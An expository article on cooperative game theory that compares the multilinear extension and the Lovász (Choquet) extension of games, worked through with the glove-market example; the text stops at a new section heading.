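# The multilinear and Lovász (Choquet) extensions of cooperative games: how they differ and what each is for

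## Cooperative games and the points between coalitions

A cooperative game assigns a number, called a worth, to every group that could form among a fixed set of players. The worth represents what the group can achieve by acting together. Economists use such games to divide joint profits and costs, and political scientists use them to measure voting power. Decision theorists and computer scientists use the same mathematics under other names. An extension of a game also assigns numbers to the cases in between, where players take part only to some degree or with some probability. The two standard extensions are the multilinear extension and the Lovász extension, which decision theorists call the Choquet integral. The multilinear extension treats players as joining independently, while the Lovász extension treats each player as joining when their level of participation reaches a threshold common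 to all. Both reproduce the worth of every group but generally differ elsewhere.

### Coalitions as corners of a cube

The players form a set N = {1, …, n}, and a coalition is any subset S of N. A game is a function v that assigns to every coalition S a real number v(S), called its worth, with v(∅) = 0. Its full name is a game with transferable utility, because the worth is money, or something like money, that the members can split in any way they please. Specifying a game with n players takes 2ⁿ − 1 worths, one for each nonempty coalition, and the definition does not restrict how they relate to one another.

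In a small example market, player 1 owns a left glove and players 2 and 3 each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1 and unpaired gloves are worth nothing, so {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} have worth 1 and every other coalition has worth 0. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, call this a traditional classroom example and trace the study of such games to a 1959 paper by Lloyd Shapley.

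A coalition can also be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each player in it and a 0 for every other player. With three players, the coalition {1,3} is (1,0,1), and the eight coalitions are the corners of the unit cube. With n players, the coalitions are the corners of the n-dimensional unit cube. A game is then a function defined only at the corners. The other points of the cube are participation vectors x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with each coordinate from 0 to 1.

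One reason to assign values to points between coalitions is that players may commit only partly. A firm may put 40 per cent of its capacity into a consortium and keep the rest for itself. Tanino (2009) explains in *Some Considerations on Extensions of Cooperative Games* that the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced "fuzzy coalitions" for such cases. A fuzzy coalition is a point of the cube.

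The coordinates can also be probabilities. Grabisch (2016), in *Remarkable polyhedra related to set functions, games and capacities*, gives the example of reliability theory, where the "players" are the components of a system and v(S) is 1 if the system runs when exactly the components in S work. The glove game then describes a machine with one part that has no substitute and another part that has a spare. An engineer who knows the probability that each component works wants to find the probability that the machine works.

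In multicriteria evaluation, criteria take the place of players. Each coordinate is a candidate's score on one criterion, and v(S) is the overall mark of a candidate with full scores on the criteria in S and zero on the rest. Real candidates rarely have only full and zero scores, so the evaluator also needs a rule for intermediate scores.

An analyst could specify the intermediate values directly, as in the multichoice games Grabisch describes, where each player has participation levels 0, 1, …, k and the analyst supplies a worth for every combination of levels. Ten players with three levels each require 59,048 worths, compared with 1,023 for the ordinary game. An extension needs only those 1,023 and computes every other value from them.

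### Unanimity games and dividends

The simplest games are the unanimity games. For a nonempty coalition T, the unanimity game u_T assigns worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of T and worth 0 to every other coalition. A coalition therefore has no worth unless it includes every member of T, and adding players from outside T doesn't change its worth.

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are unique. The weight on u_T is the dividend of T, written d(T). Since u_T contributes to v(S) only when T lies inside S,

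v(S) = Σ d(T), summed over all nonempty T ⊆ S.

To find the dividends, start with the smallest coalitions. A single player's dividend is that player's own worth. The dividend of a pair is what the two earn together beyond what they earn separately: d({i,j}) = v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). For a larger coalition T, take v(T) and subtract the dividends of all its smaller subcoalitions. Each step has exactly one answer, which is why the weights are unique. Unrolling the recursion gives the inverse formula

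d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S), summed over all S ⊆ T,

where |T| is the number of players in T. Game theorists speak of Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. In other fields the same numbers go by the name of Möbius transform or Möbius coefficients.

For the glove game the results are these:

| Coalition | Corner of the cube | Worth | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 |
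| {2} | (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| {1,3} | (1,0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| {2,3} | (0,1,1) | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1) | 1 | −1 |

The −1 in the last row corrects a double count. Players 1 and 2 can make a pair, and so can players 1 and 3, but there is only one left glove, so the three together can make only one pair.

Dividends can be much larger than the worths they are calculated from. Grabisch reports bounds that he and Pedro Miranda proved for games in which a coalition's worth never falls as members join and never exceeds 1. In such a game, the dividend of a seven-player coalition can range from −20 to 15, and that of a twelve-player coalition from −462 to 462. A large dividend is therefore weak evidence that the coalition achieves much, because it may mostly be cancelling other dividends of the opposite sign.

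### Supermodular games, submodular games and capacities

A game is supermodular if, for all coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

Equivalently, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) whenever S lies inside T and player i is outside T. Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, gives a short proof. Applying the inequality to S ∪ {i} and T, whose union is T ∪ {i} and whose intersection is S, gives the statement about players. For the converse, we add the players who are in S but not in T one at a time, both to S ∩ T and to T. Each player adds at least as much to the coalition built from T as to the one built from S ∩ T, and summing these contributions gives the inequality.

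A submodular game satisfies the reverse inequality, so a player's contribution shrinks or stays the same as the coalition grows. Games that satisfy both inequalities are additive, meaning the worth of a coalition is the sum of its members' individual worths.

The glove game is neither supermodular nor submodular. For S = {1,2} and T = {1,3}, the union and intersection are worth 1 + 0, which is less than the 1 + 1 that S and T are worth, so the game is not supermodular. For S = {1} and T = {2}, the union is worth 1, while S, T and their intersection are all worth 0, so the game is not submodular. A right glove adds value when it joins an unmatched left glove, but adds nothing alone or once player 1 has a partner. Left and right gloves are complements, while the two right gloves are substitutes, so neither inequality holds across the whole market.

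Game theorists call a supermodular game a convex game. Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971) explains the term by the incentives to join a coalition, which increase as the coalition grows. Decision theorists speak of a convex capacity, and *Introduction to the Mathematics of Ambiguity* (Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2003) uses one definition, "convex (supermodular)", for both games and capacities. In both terms, "convex" means supermodular and is not a claim that some function on the cube is convex.

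A capacity is a game in which adding members never lowers a coalition's worth and the full set N has worth 1. In decision theory, N is the set of possible states of the world, its subsets are events, and v(S) measures how likely a person considers the event S to be. An additive capacity is an ordinary probability. If a capacity is not additive, the values a person assigns to an event and its complement may not sum to 1. In multicriteria decision-making, v(S) is the weight of a group S of criteria, which can be more or less than the sum of their individual weights. Grabisch imposes the condition v(N) = 1 for convenience, but Marinacci and Montrucchio leave it out.

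The glove game is a simple game, meaning a capacity whose only values are 0 and 1. One can read it as a voting rule for a committee in which a motion passes if member 1 and at least one of the other two members support it.

### Dividing the worth

Suppose that all the players cooperate and have v(N) to share. Let pᵢ be the payoff to player i, and p(S) the total payoff to the members of S. The core is the set of payoff vectors with

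p(N) = v(N) and p(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The core consists of the divisions that give every coalition at least its own worth, so no coalition's members could do better by leaving.

The core of the glove game is the single point (1,0,0). Players 1 and 2 must together receive at least 1, which is all there is, so nothing remains for player 3. By the same argument with players 1 and 3, nothing remains for player 2. The owners of the right gloves get nothing, even though player 1 needs one of them, because whenever one asks for a positive amount, the other can offer to take less. Apartsin and Holzman prove a general version for markets in which each trader holds one unit of one good. The core then consists of the vectors that give 1 to each owner of a scarcest good and 0 to everyone else, together with all weighted averages of such vectors. If a fourth player arrived with a second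 left glove, both kinds would be equally scarce, and any split of a pair's value would be possible as long as the price was the same for everyone.

The core can also be empty. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, restate that in a three-player game where separate coalitions never lose by merging, the core is nonempty exactly when v({1,2}) + v({1,3}) + v({2,3}) ≤ 2v(N). In the glove game, both sides equal 2. If the two right gloves together had any positive value, with everything else unchanged, the core would be empty.

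The Shapley value divides v(N) by average contribution instead of by bargaining threats. Let the players arrive one at a time in some order, and pay each of them what they add on arrival. The resulting list of payments is the marginal vector of that order, and the Shapley value is the average of the marginal vectors over all n! orders. Collecting the orders in which the same coalition S arrives before player i gives the usual formula:

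φᵢ = Σ (|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all S without player i.

Three players can arrive in six orders. Player 1 completes the pair in the four orders where another player arrives first, player 2 does so only in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 3 only in the order 1, 3, 2. The Shapley value is therefore (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Dividends give the same answer faster because the Shapley value, as Tanino notes, splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition. Player 1 gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and players 2 and 3 each get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

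The Shapley value of the glove game is outside its core, because it gives players 1 and 2 a total of 5/6 when they could earn 1 together. This is not especially rare. Dehez and Pacini consider three-player games that have a core and in which merging coalitions never lowers their total worth. They calculate that if all such games (on a common scale) are equally likely, the Shapley value is in the core for 64 per cent of them. Only 30 per cent are supermodular, the case in which Shapley proved that his value is always in the core.

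The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting and takes its name from John Banzhaf, who published *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* in the Rutgers Law Review in 1965. It averages a player's contributions too, but with equal weight on every coalition of the other players:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all S without player i.

Player 1 adds 1 to three of the four coalitions of the other players, and players 2 and 3 each add 1 only to {1}, so the Banzhaf value of the glove game is (3/4, 1/4, 1/4). These numbers sum to 5/4, more than the market is worth, so the players could not all collect them as payments, but they make sense as measures of influence.

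### Filling in the cube

Suppose player 1 is certain to be in the market and players 2 and 3 each turn up with probability 1/2. The participation vector is (1, 1/2, 1/2), and the natural value to give it is the probability that a pair forms. That probability is 3/4 if players 2 and 3 toss separate coins, and 1/2 if one coin decides for both. The worths at the corners are the same in both cases, so the game alone does not determine the value at this vector.

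The same choice appears in the algebra. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) points out that, at a corner, one can write a unanimity game as either the product or the minimum of its members' coordinates, since the two agree for zeros and ones. But for two players at 1/2, the product is 1/4 and the minimum is 1/2. Infinitely many other functions also match v at every corner, so choosing one requires further conditions, and the choice of function depends on which conditions we impose.

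Choquet (1954) used the common-threshold rule in *Theory of capacities* to extend functions of sets to functions of functions. Owen (1972) introduced the independent rule in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* to help compute the values of large games. Lovász (1983) brought the common-threshold rule into combinatorial optimisation in *Submodular functions and convexity*.

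## The multilinear extension: players join independently

To find the value at a participation vector x, Owen multiplies each coalition's worth by a product of coordinates and adds up the results:

F(x) = Σ v(S) · ∏ xᵢ · ∏ (1 − xⱼ), summed over all S ⊆ N,

where the first product runs over the players i in S and the second over the players j outside S. The function F is the multilinear extension of v. At the corner for a coalition S, the weight on v(S) is 1 and every other weight is 0, so F equals v(S) there.

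Suppose each player i joins with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The two products multiplied together give the probability that exactly the coalition S forms, so F(x) is the expected worth of the coalition that forms. For the glove game at (1, 1/2, 1/2), F is 3/4, the same value that separate coin tosses gave.

Other fields use the same function. *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria* (Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick, 2008) identifies it with the "multilinear model" of multiattribute utility theory. In submodular optimisation, *Extending the Extension* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) credits the function to Călinescu and colleagues.

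### Uniqueness and the dividend form

F is linear in each coordinate xᵢ when the others are held fixed, because every term contains either xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ exactly once. F is also the only function with this property that agrees with v at the corners. Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio (2025), in *The algebraic structures of social organizations*, credit this theorem to Owen, and Dughmi (2009), in *Submodular Functions*, notes that it follows by induction on the number of coordinates.

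To see why, let G be any function that is linear in each coordinate and agrees with v at the corners. The two endpoints of a straight line determine every point between them, so

G(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = x₁ · G(1, x₂, …, xₙ) + (1 − x₁) · G(0, x₂, …, xₙ).

In both values of G on the right, the first coordinate is now 0 or 1. Applying the same step to x₂ splits each of these values into two terms, and continuing through xₙ leaves only values at corners. The value at the corner for S is v(S), and it is multiplied by xᵢ for each member i of S and by 1 − xⱼ for each non-member j. The sum of these terms is Owen's formula, so G = F.

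Uniqueness gives a second formula with almost no work:

F(x) = Σ d(T) · ∏ xᵢ, summed over all nonempty T ⊆ N,

where the product runs over the members of T. The right-hand side is linear in each coordinate. At the corner for S, the product is 1 if T lies inside S and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total of the dividends inside S, which is v(S). The two formulas must therefore define the same function. In terms of probability, the product is the chance that all the members of T turn up, and T's dividend counts only when they do.

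For the glove game, with its three non-zero dividends, this gives

F(x) = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), F is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.375. Owen's formula gives the same answer, because each of the eight coalitions forms with probability 1/8 and three of them are worth 1. At (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), F is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. F factors as x₁ · (1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)), which is the probability that the left glove and at least one right glove arrive.

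Independence also makes F convenient for compound games, in which each player of a top-level game stands for a group with a game of its own. Laplace Mermoud and Roca i Lucio give the example of a parliament whose members each represent a constituency. They restate a theorem of Owen's for non-negative games in which each group's full coalition has worth 1. Under this theorem, replacing each coordinate in the top-level game's extension with the extension of that group's game gives the extension of the compound game. If the left glove belongs to two partners, a and b, who must both agree to sell, then x₁ becomes xₐx_b, and the compound game's extension is xₐx_b(x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃). When each of the four people joins with probability 1/2, its value is 0.1875.

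### Derivatives as expected contributions

Because F is linear in xᵢ, its slope in that direction is the difference between its values at xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ = 0. Writing out both values with Owen's formula and pairing each coalition S ∪ {i} with S gives

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σ P(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over all S without player i,

where P(S) is the probability that exactly the players in S turn up from among the others. The first derivative is therefore player i's expected marginal contribution. It doesn't depend on xᵢ, so it gives the exact effect of a change of any size in that coordinate. In the glove game ∂F/∂x₁ is 0.75 when x₂ and x₃ are 0.5. Raising x₁ from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore adds 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, which is the step from 0.375 to 0.6.

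When everyone else joins with the same probability t, P(S) depends only on the size of S. It equals t^|S| · (1 − t)^(n − 1 − |S|), as Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) write in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Averaging the derivative over all t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, and evaluating it at t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, as Owen showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* (1975).

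Differentiating again with respect to a different player j gives

∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = Σ P(S) · (v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)), summed over all S without i and j,

where P(S) now refers to the players other than i and j. The bracket is the amount by which player j's arrival changes player i's contribution to S. It is positive if the two are complements alongside S and negative if they are substitutes. The mixed derivative is their expected interaction. Differentiating twice with respect to the same player gives 0, since F is linear in each coordinate.

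| Derivative in the glove game | Formula | At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | At (0.8, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's contribution | x₂ + x₃ − x₂x₃ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Player 2's contribution | x₁(1 − x₃) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Player 3's contribution | x₁(1 − x₂) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Interaction of 1 and 2 | 1 − x₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of 1 and 3 | 1 − x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interaction of 2 and 3 | −x₁ | −0.5 | −0.8 |

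Player 2 contributes only when player 1 is present and player 3 is absent, which has probability x₁(1 − x₃). The two right gloves are substitutes whenever x₁ is positive, and they become stronger substitutes as x₁ increases.

The sign of an interaction can also change from one part of the cube to another. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) uses the example of a three-player majority game, where any two players can win. The interaction of players i and j is 1 − 2xₖ, where k is the third player. They are substitutes if k will almost certainly join, because one more vote is then enough, and complements if k will almost certainly stay away, because both then have to join. At xₖ = 1/2 the two effects cancel, so an average interaction of zero doesn't mean that the players have no effect on each other.

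Marichal and Mathonet also give a formula that links the higher derivatives of F to the dividends. Differentiating F once with respect to the coordinate of each player in T gives d(T) plus terms that contain the coordinates of players outside T. Those terms are 0 when all coordinates are 0, so d(T) equals this derivative at the corner for the empty coalition.

### What the game implies for the shape of F

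If adding members never lowers a coalition's worth, every marginal contribution is at least 0, and so is every first derivative. F therefore never falls as a coordinate rises. The converse holds because F equals v at the corners. Dughmi gives another proof of the first direction, in which each player draws a separate random number between 0 and 1 and joins if it is at most xᵢ. Raising the coordinates while keeping the same draws can only add players to the coalition.

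This guarantee holds only within the cube. Grabisch and colleagues take a two-player game in which each player alone is worth 0.9 and both together are worth 1. The dividend of the pair is −0.8, so F = 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.8x₁x₂. F equals 1 at (1, 1) but −1.8 at (3, 3), where the factors 1 − xᵢ are negative and the weights are no longer probabilities. They conclude that the formula suits only scores with fixed lower and upper limits.

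In a supermodular game, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition, so every bracket in the second-derivative formula is at least 0, and so is every mixed derivative. In a submodular game, they are all at most 0. The converses also hold, because at a corner the formula reduces to a single bracket.

The multilinear extension of a supermodular game is therefore supermodular on the whole cube: F(x ∨ y) + F(x ∧ y) ≥ F(x) + F(y), where ∨ takes the larger of each pair of coordinates and ∧ the smaller. Tanino states this for games with nonnegative dividends, but the signs of the mixed derivatives show that supermodularity is enough.

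The same signs determine how F curves. Along a line on which no coordinate decreases, the second derivative of F is a sum of mixed derivatives with non-negative weights, so F is convex if the game is supermodular and concave if it is submodular. Dughmi calls F "up-concave" in the submodular case. Along a line that raises xᵢ and lowers xⱼ by the same amount, the second derivative is −2 · ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, so the curvature is reversed. For example, the unanimity game of two players has F = x₁x₂, which is convex along the diagonal (t, t), where it equals t², and concave along the line (t, 1 − t), where it equals t(1 − t). Whenever some mixed derivative is non-zero, F curves up in one direction and down in another, so only an additive game has an extension that is convex or concave on the whole cube.

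F is a polynomial, so it is smooth, but it generally curves along the diagonal, where all players have the same coordinate t. In the glove game F(t, t, t) = 2t² − t³, which is about 0.109 at t = 0.25, 0.375 at t = 0.5 and 1 at t = 1. Doubling every coordinate multiplies the value by about 3.4 the first time and by about 2.7 the second. This happens because doubling all coordinates multiplies the term for T in the dividend form by 2 to the power |T|, so only the terms for single players double. If F(tx) = t · F(x) holds throughout the cube, all dividends of larger coalitions must be 0, and the game is additive.

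This curvature is correct for the machine whose parts fail independently, since doubling every part's reliability should more than double the chance that two essential parts both work. It is harder to defend when the coordinates are shares of capacity, because one may want half of everyone's capacity to yield half the worth.

### The cost of evaluating F

Owen's formula has 2ⁿ terms, one for each coalition. When every coordinate lies strictly between 0 and 1, every coalition has a positive probability, so changing any single worth changes the value of F. With 20 players the formula has about a million terms, and with 50 about 10¹⁵. Players with coordinates of 0 or 1 don't add to the count, so 2ᵏ worths are enough if only k coordinates lie in between. Buchbinder and Feldman use the same count for an enlarged version of F that has a coordinate for every coalition. Their optimisation algorithm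 keeps nearly all of those coordinates at 0, so it can compute exact values without random sampling.

Finding a single worth can also take a lot of computation. In the application Liu and colleagues study, the players are the input features of a machine-learning model and v(S) is the accuracy of a model trained only on the features in S, so every new coalition requires another training run.

The dividend form is quick to evaluate when few dividends are non-zero. If 50 players interact only in pairs, there are at most 1,275 terms. Someone who can only look up worths one at a time must first find the non-zero dividends. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding them without checking every coalition. If at most s dividends are non-zero, all for coalitions of at most d players, the method needs on the order of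 s · d · log(n/d) worths. It repeatedly splits the dividends into groups and discards any group whose sum is 0, which is safe only if non-zero dividends never cancel. The glove game violates this assumption because the non-zero dividends of the coalitions containing player 2 are 1 and −1.

F can have a short formula even when no dividend is 0. Suppose member i of a team succeeds with probability pᵢ, independently of the rest, and v(S) is the probability that at least one member of S succeeds. If every pᵢ is positive, all 2ⁿ − 1 dividends are non-zero. Yet *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives the extension as F(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − pⱼxⱼ), with one factor per player. By uniqueness, any formula that is linear in each coordinate and agrees with v at the corners must be F.

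Özcan, Moharrer and Ioannidis (2021), in *Submodular Maximization via Taylor Series Approximation*, apply this to coverage functions. If the players are billboards and v(S) is the number of people who pass at least one billboard in S, then F is the sum, over people, of the probability that at least one billboard on their route is in use. They also treat worths that are a non-linear function, such as a logarithm, of a quantity like this. They approximate the function by a polynomial and replace every power of xᵢ with xᵢ, which leaves the polynomial's values at the corners unchanged because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. In their experiments, this gave 74 per cent less error than random sampling and took 89 per cent less time.

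For a game with no known structure, Buchbinder and Feldman call sampling the only known way to avoid exponential computation. One draws a coalition by letting each player i join independently with probability xᵢ, looks up its worth, and averages over many draws. If all worths lie between 0 and 1, the standard error after m draws is at most 1/(2√m), whatever the number of players, so 10,000 draws keep it at or below 0.005. To estimate the first derivative with respect to xᵢ, one averages the difference in worth with and without player i.

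Very precise estimates need many more draws. Özcan and colleagues quote a number of draws sufficient for a standard guarantee for an optimisation algorithm that uses these derivatives. With 100 players and coalitions of at most 10, it comes to about nine trillion draws per estimate. This number covers the worst case, so typical problems may need fewer.

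## The Lovász extension: players join under one threshold

Computing F exactly can require the worths of all 2ⁿ coalitions, because players who join independently can form any coalition. In the Lovász extension L, all players share one threshold t, and player i joins if xᵢ is at least t. As t falls from 1 to 0, the players join in order of their coordinates, highest first, so at most n nonempty coalitions can form, each containing the one before it.

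### Cutting a vector into layers

Suppose the three glove owners all arrive when the market opens, and each coordinate is the share of the day for which that owner stays. At (0.6, 0.9, 0.3), all three are present for the first 0.3 of the day, players 1 and 2 for the next 0.3, and player 2 alone for another 0.3. If a coalition earns its worth over a full day, the day's earnings are 0.6:

| Layer | Thickness | Players who reach it | Worth | Thickness × worth |
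|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 | {1,2,3} | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | {1,2} | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.3 | {2} | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 | ∅ | 0 | 0 |

This total is L(0.6, 0.9, 0.3). In general, let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ be the coordinates of x sorted from highest to lowest, with aₙ₊₁ = 0, and let Sₖ be the coalition of the k players with the highest coordinates. Then

L(x) = Σ (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · v(Sₖ), summed over k = 1, …, n.

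If two players tie, either can come first, because the layer between them has thickness 0. At the corner for a coalition S, the only layer of positive thickness that any player reaches has thickness 1. Exactly the members of S reach it, so L equals v(S).

### The threshold integral and its two names

The layer sum is also an integral over thresholds:

L(x) = ∫ v({i : xᵢ ≥ t}) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1.

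In *Submodular Functions, Optimization, and Applications to Machine Learning*, Bilmes (2020) connects the two by splitting the integral at the coordinates. When t lies between aₖ₊₁ and aₖ, the players who reach it form Sₖ, so this interval contributes (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · v(Sₖ). Above a₁ no player takes part, and the empty coalition has worth 0.

If the threshold t is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, player i joins with probability xᵢ, and L(x) is the expected worth of the coalition that forms. For the glove game at (1, 1/2, 1/2), L(x) is 1/2, the same as when one coin flip decides whether both owners of right gloves join. *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025) uses a random threshold for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Each label has a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier draws one t and returns every label whose score is at least t.

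Choquet used the integral for a different purpose, to define convergence for sequences of increasing set functions. The definition is in the last chapter of his *Theory of capacities*, which began with a question about Newtonian capacity, a measure of how much charge a conductor holds at a given voltage. He noted that when the set function is additive, the integral is the ordinary one, which with finitely many players is the weighted sum Σ v({i}) · xᵢ.

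Lovász proposed the formula independently, according to *Choquet-type extensions of set-pair functions* (2026), in his work on submodular functions in combinatorial optimisation. *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007) describes how the Lovász extension then entered cooperative game theory, and how work on decision-making identified it, for monotone games, with the discrete Choquet integral. Both names are still used, and *Measurable Matroids* (2026) combines them as the "Choquet–Lovász extension".

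The terms "Lovász extension" and "Choquet integral" can differ in scope. Choquet assumed that the set function is increasing, which guarantees that the integral exists even on an infinite set. With n players, the integrand takes at most n + 1 values, so the integral exists for every game. *Choquet extension of non-monotone submodular setfunctions* (Lovász, 2025) proves that it also exists on infinite sets for every bounded submodular function, monotone or not.

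Non-monotone functions matter in optimisation because many problems concern cuts in networks. In a network with a single link, between players 1 and 2, let v(S) be the number of links from S to players outside it. Each player alone has worth 1, and the two together have worth 0. Exactly one player joins when the threshold lies between x₁ and x₂, and the worth is 0 at thresholds outside that range, so L(x) = |x₁ − x₂|.

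*Axiomatizations of signed discrete Choquet integrals* (Cardin, Couceiro and colleagues, 2010) reserves "Choquet integral" for monotone games and non-negative vectors, and uses "signed Choquet integral" for arbitrary games and vectors. Its "Lovász extension" also covers set functions that give the empty set a non-zero value. Dughmi defines the Lovász extension only on the cube, while *Core-based criterion for extreme supermodular functions* (2014) defines it for all non-negative vectors. For those vectors, the integral runs up to the highest coordinate instead of stopping at 1; negative coordinates need a further correction. These definitions give the same values wherever they overlap.

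### Dividends times minima

For a fixed x, the layer formula is a weighted sum of worths, so the extension of a sum of games is the sum of their extensions. It is therefore enough to extend the unanimity games. The players who reach the threshold include all of T exactly when t is no higher than the smallest coordinate in T, so the extension of u_T is that smallest coordinate. Weighting the unanimity games by their dividends gives

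L(x) = Σ d(T) · min xᵢ, summed over all nonempty T ⊆ N,

where the minimum runs over the members of T. This is the dividend form of F with a minimum in place of each product.

For the glove game,

L(x) = min(x₁, x₂) + min(x₁, x₃) − min(x₁, x₂, x₃).

The third term equals the smaller of the first two, so subtracting it leaves the larger:

L(x) = min(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)).

The Lovász extension is the highest threshold that both the left glove and at least one right glove reach. It is 0.5 at both (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), while the multilinear extension F rises from 0.375 at the first point to 0.6 at the second.

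Couceiro and Marichal (2011), in *Axiomatizations of quasi-Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions*, give a matching formula with maxima. It uses the dividends d* of the dual game, in which the worth of S is v(N) − v(N \ S), the amount that the full set loses when S leaves:

L(x) = Σ d*(T) · max xᵢ, summed over all nonempty T ⊆ N.

We can check this by treating the players below the threshold as having left. The worth of those who remain is v(N) minus the dual worth of those who left. All of T has left when t is above the largest coordinate in T, which has probability 1 − max xᵢ. Hence L(x) = v(N) − Σ d*(T) · (1 − max xᵢ). Since the dual dividends sum to v(N), this simplifies to Σ d*(T) · max xᵢ. For the glove game, the formula gives x₁ + max(x₂, x₃) − max(x₁, x₂, x₃), which is again the smaller of x₁ and max(x₂, x₃).

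### Coordinates times a marginal vector

The same total can be split by player. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, player i arrives when it reaches xᵢ and stays for the rest of the way, a stretch of length xᵢ. On arrival the player adds a marginal contribution to the coalition already there. If m is the marginal vector of the order from highest to lowest coordinate, then

L(x) = Σ mᵢ · xᵢ, summed over all players i.

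Bilmes obtains this by regrouping the layer sum, in which aₖ multiplies both v(Sₖ) and −v(Sₖ₋₁). The difference v(Sₖ) − v(Sₖ₋₁) is what the k-th player adds. At (0.6, 0.9, 0.3), the order is 2, 1, 3. Player 1 completes the pair, so the marginal vector is (1, 0, 0) and L is 0.6. In *The Lovász Extension of Market Games* (2004), Algaba, Bilbao, Fernández and colleagues use marginal vectors and dividends to study L for cooperative games.

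The marginal vector depends only on the order of x's coordinates. The participation vectors with a given order form a simplex, the n-dimensional counterpart of a triangle, and the n! orders divide the cube into n! simplices of equal volume. With two players, the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1) divides the square into two triangles. With three, the cube is divided into six tetrahedra that share the diagonal from (0,0,0) to (1,1,1). The corners of each simplex are the n + 1 coalitions, from ∅ to N, that form as the players arrive in its order.

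Inside each simplex, L is linear, and its gradient is the marginal vector of that order. An affine function on a simplex is determined by its values at the n + 1 corners, so L is the only function that is affine on every simplex and agrees with v at the corners of the cube. Marichal and Mathonet define L by this property.

| Order in the glove game, highest coordinate first | Marginal vector | Formula for L |
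|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | (0, 1, 0) | x₂ |
| 1, 3, 2 | (0, 0, 1) | x₃ |
| 2, 1, 3 | (1, 0, 0) | x₁ |
| 2, 3, 1 | (1, 0, 0) | x₁ |
| 3, 1, 2 | (1, 0, 0) | x₁ |
| 3, 2, 1 | (1, 0, 0) | x₁ |

L equals the left glove's coordinate, x₁, or the higher of the two right-glove coordinates, whichever is smaller.

### Where L has kinks

Two neighbouring simplices meet where two players, i and j, have equal coordinates. L is continuous there, but its gradient can jump. Let S be the coalition of players with higher coordinates. Player i adds v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) when arriving before j, and v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {j}) when arriving after j. The second amount exceeds the first by

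v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S),

the same bracket that appears in the mixed derivatives of F. In F, the interaction between two players produces curvature spread across the cube. In L, it produces a crease where their coordinates are equal, and if the bracket is 0 there is no crease. When xᵢ rises past xⱼ, the slope of L in xᵢ falls by the value of the bracket. Complements therefore bend L downwards and substitutes bend it upwards, which is why L is concave exactly when the game is supermodular.

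In the glove game with x₂ and x₃ fixed at 0.5, L is min(x₁, 0.5), so it rises one for one with x₁ until x₁ reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. F rises with x₁ at a constant slope of 0.75.

L has a different kink at (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), where the two right-glove players tie. Raising x₂ to 0.6 raises L to 0.6, but lowering x₂ to 0.4 leaves L at 0.5, because player 3 still stays until 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), raising any one coordinate to 0.6 leaves L at 0.5, but raising all three raises it to 0.6. The combined effect at such a point isn't the sum of the separate effects, so L has no gradient there.

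### Scaling and adding vectors

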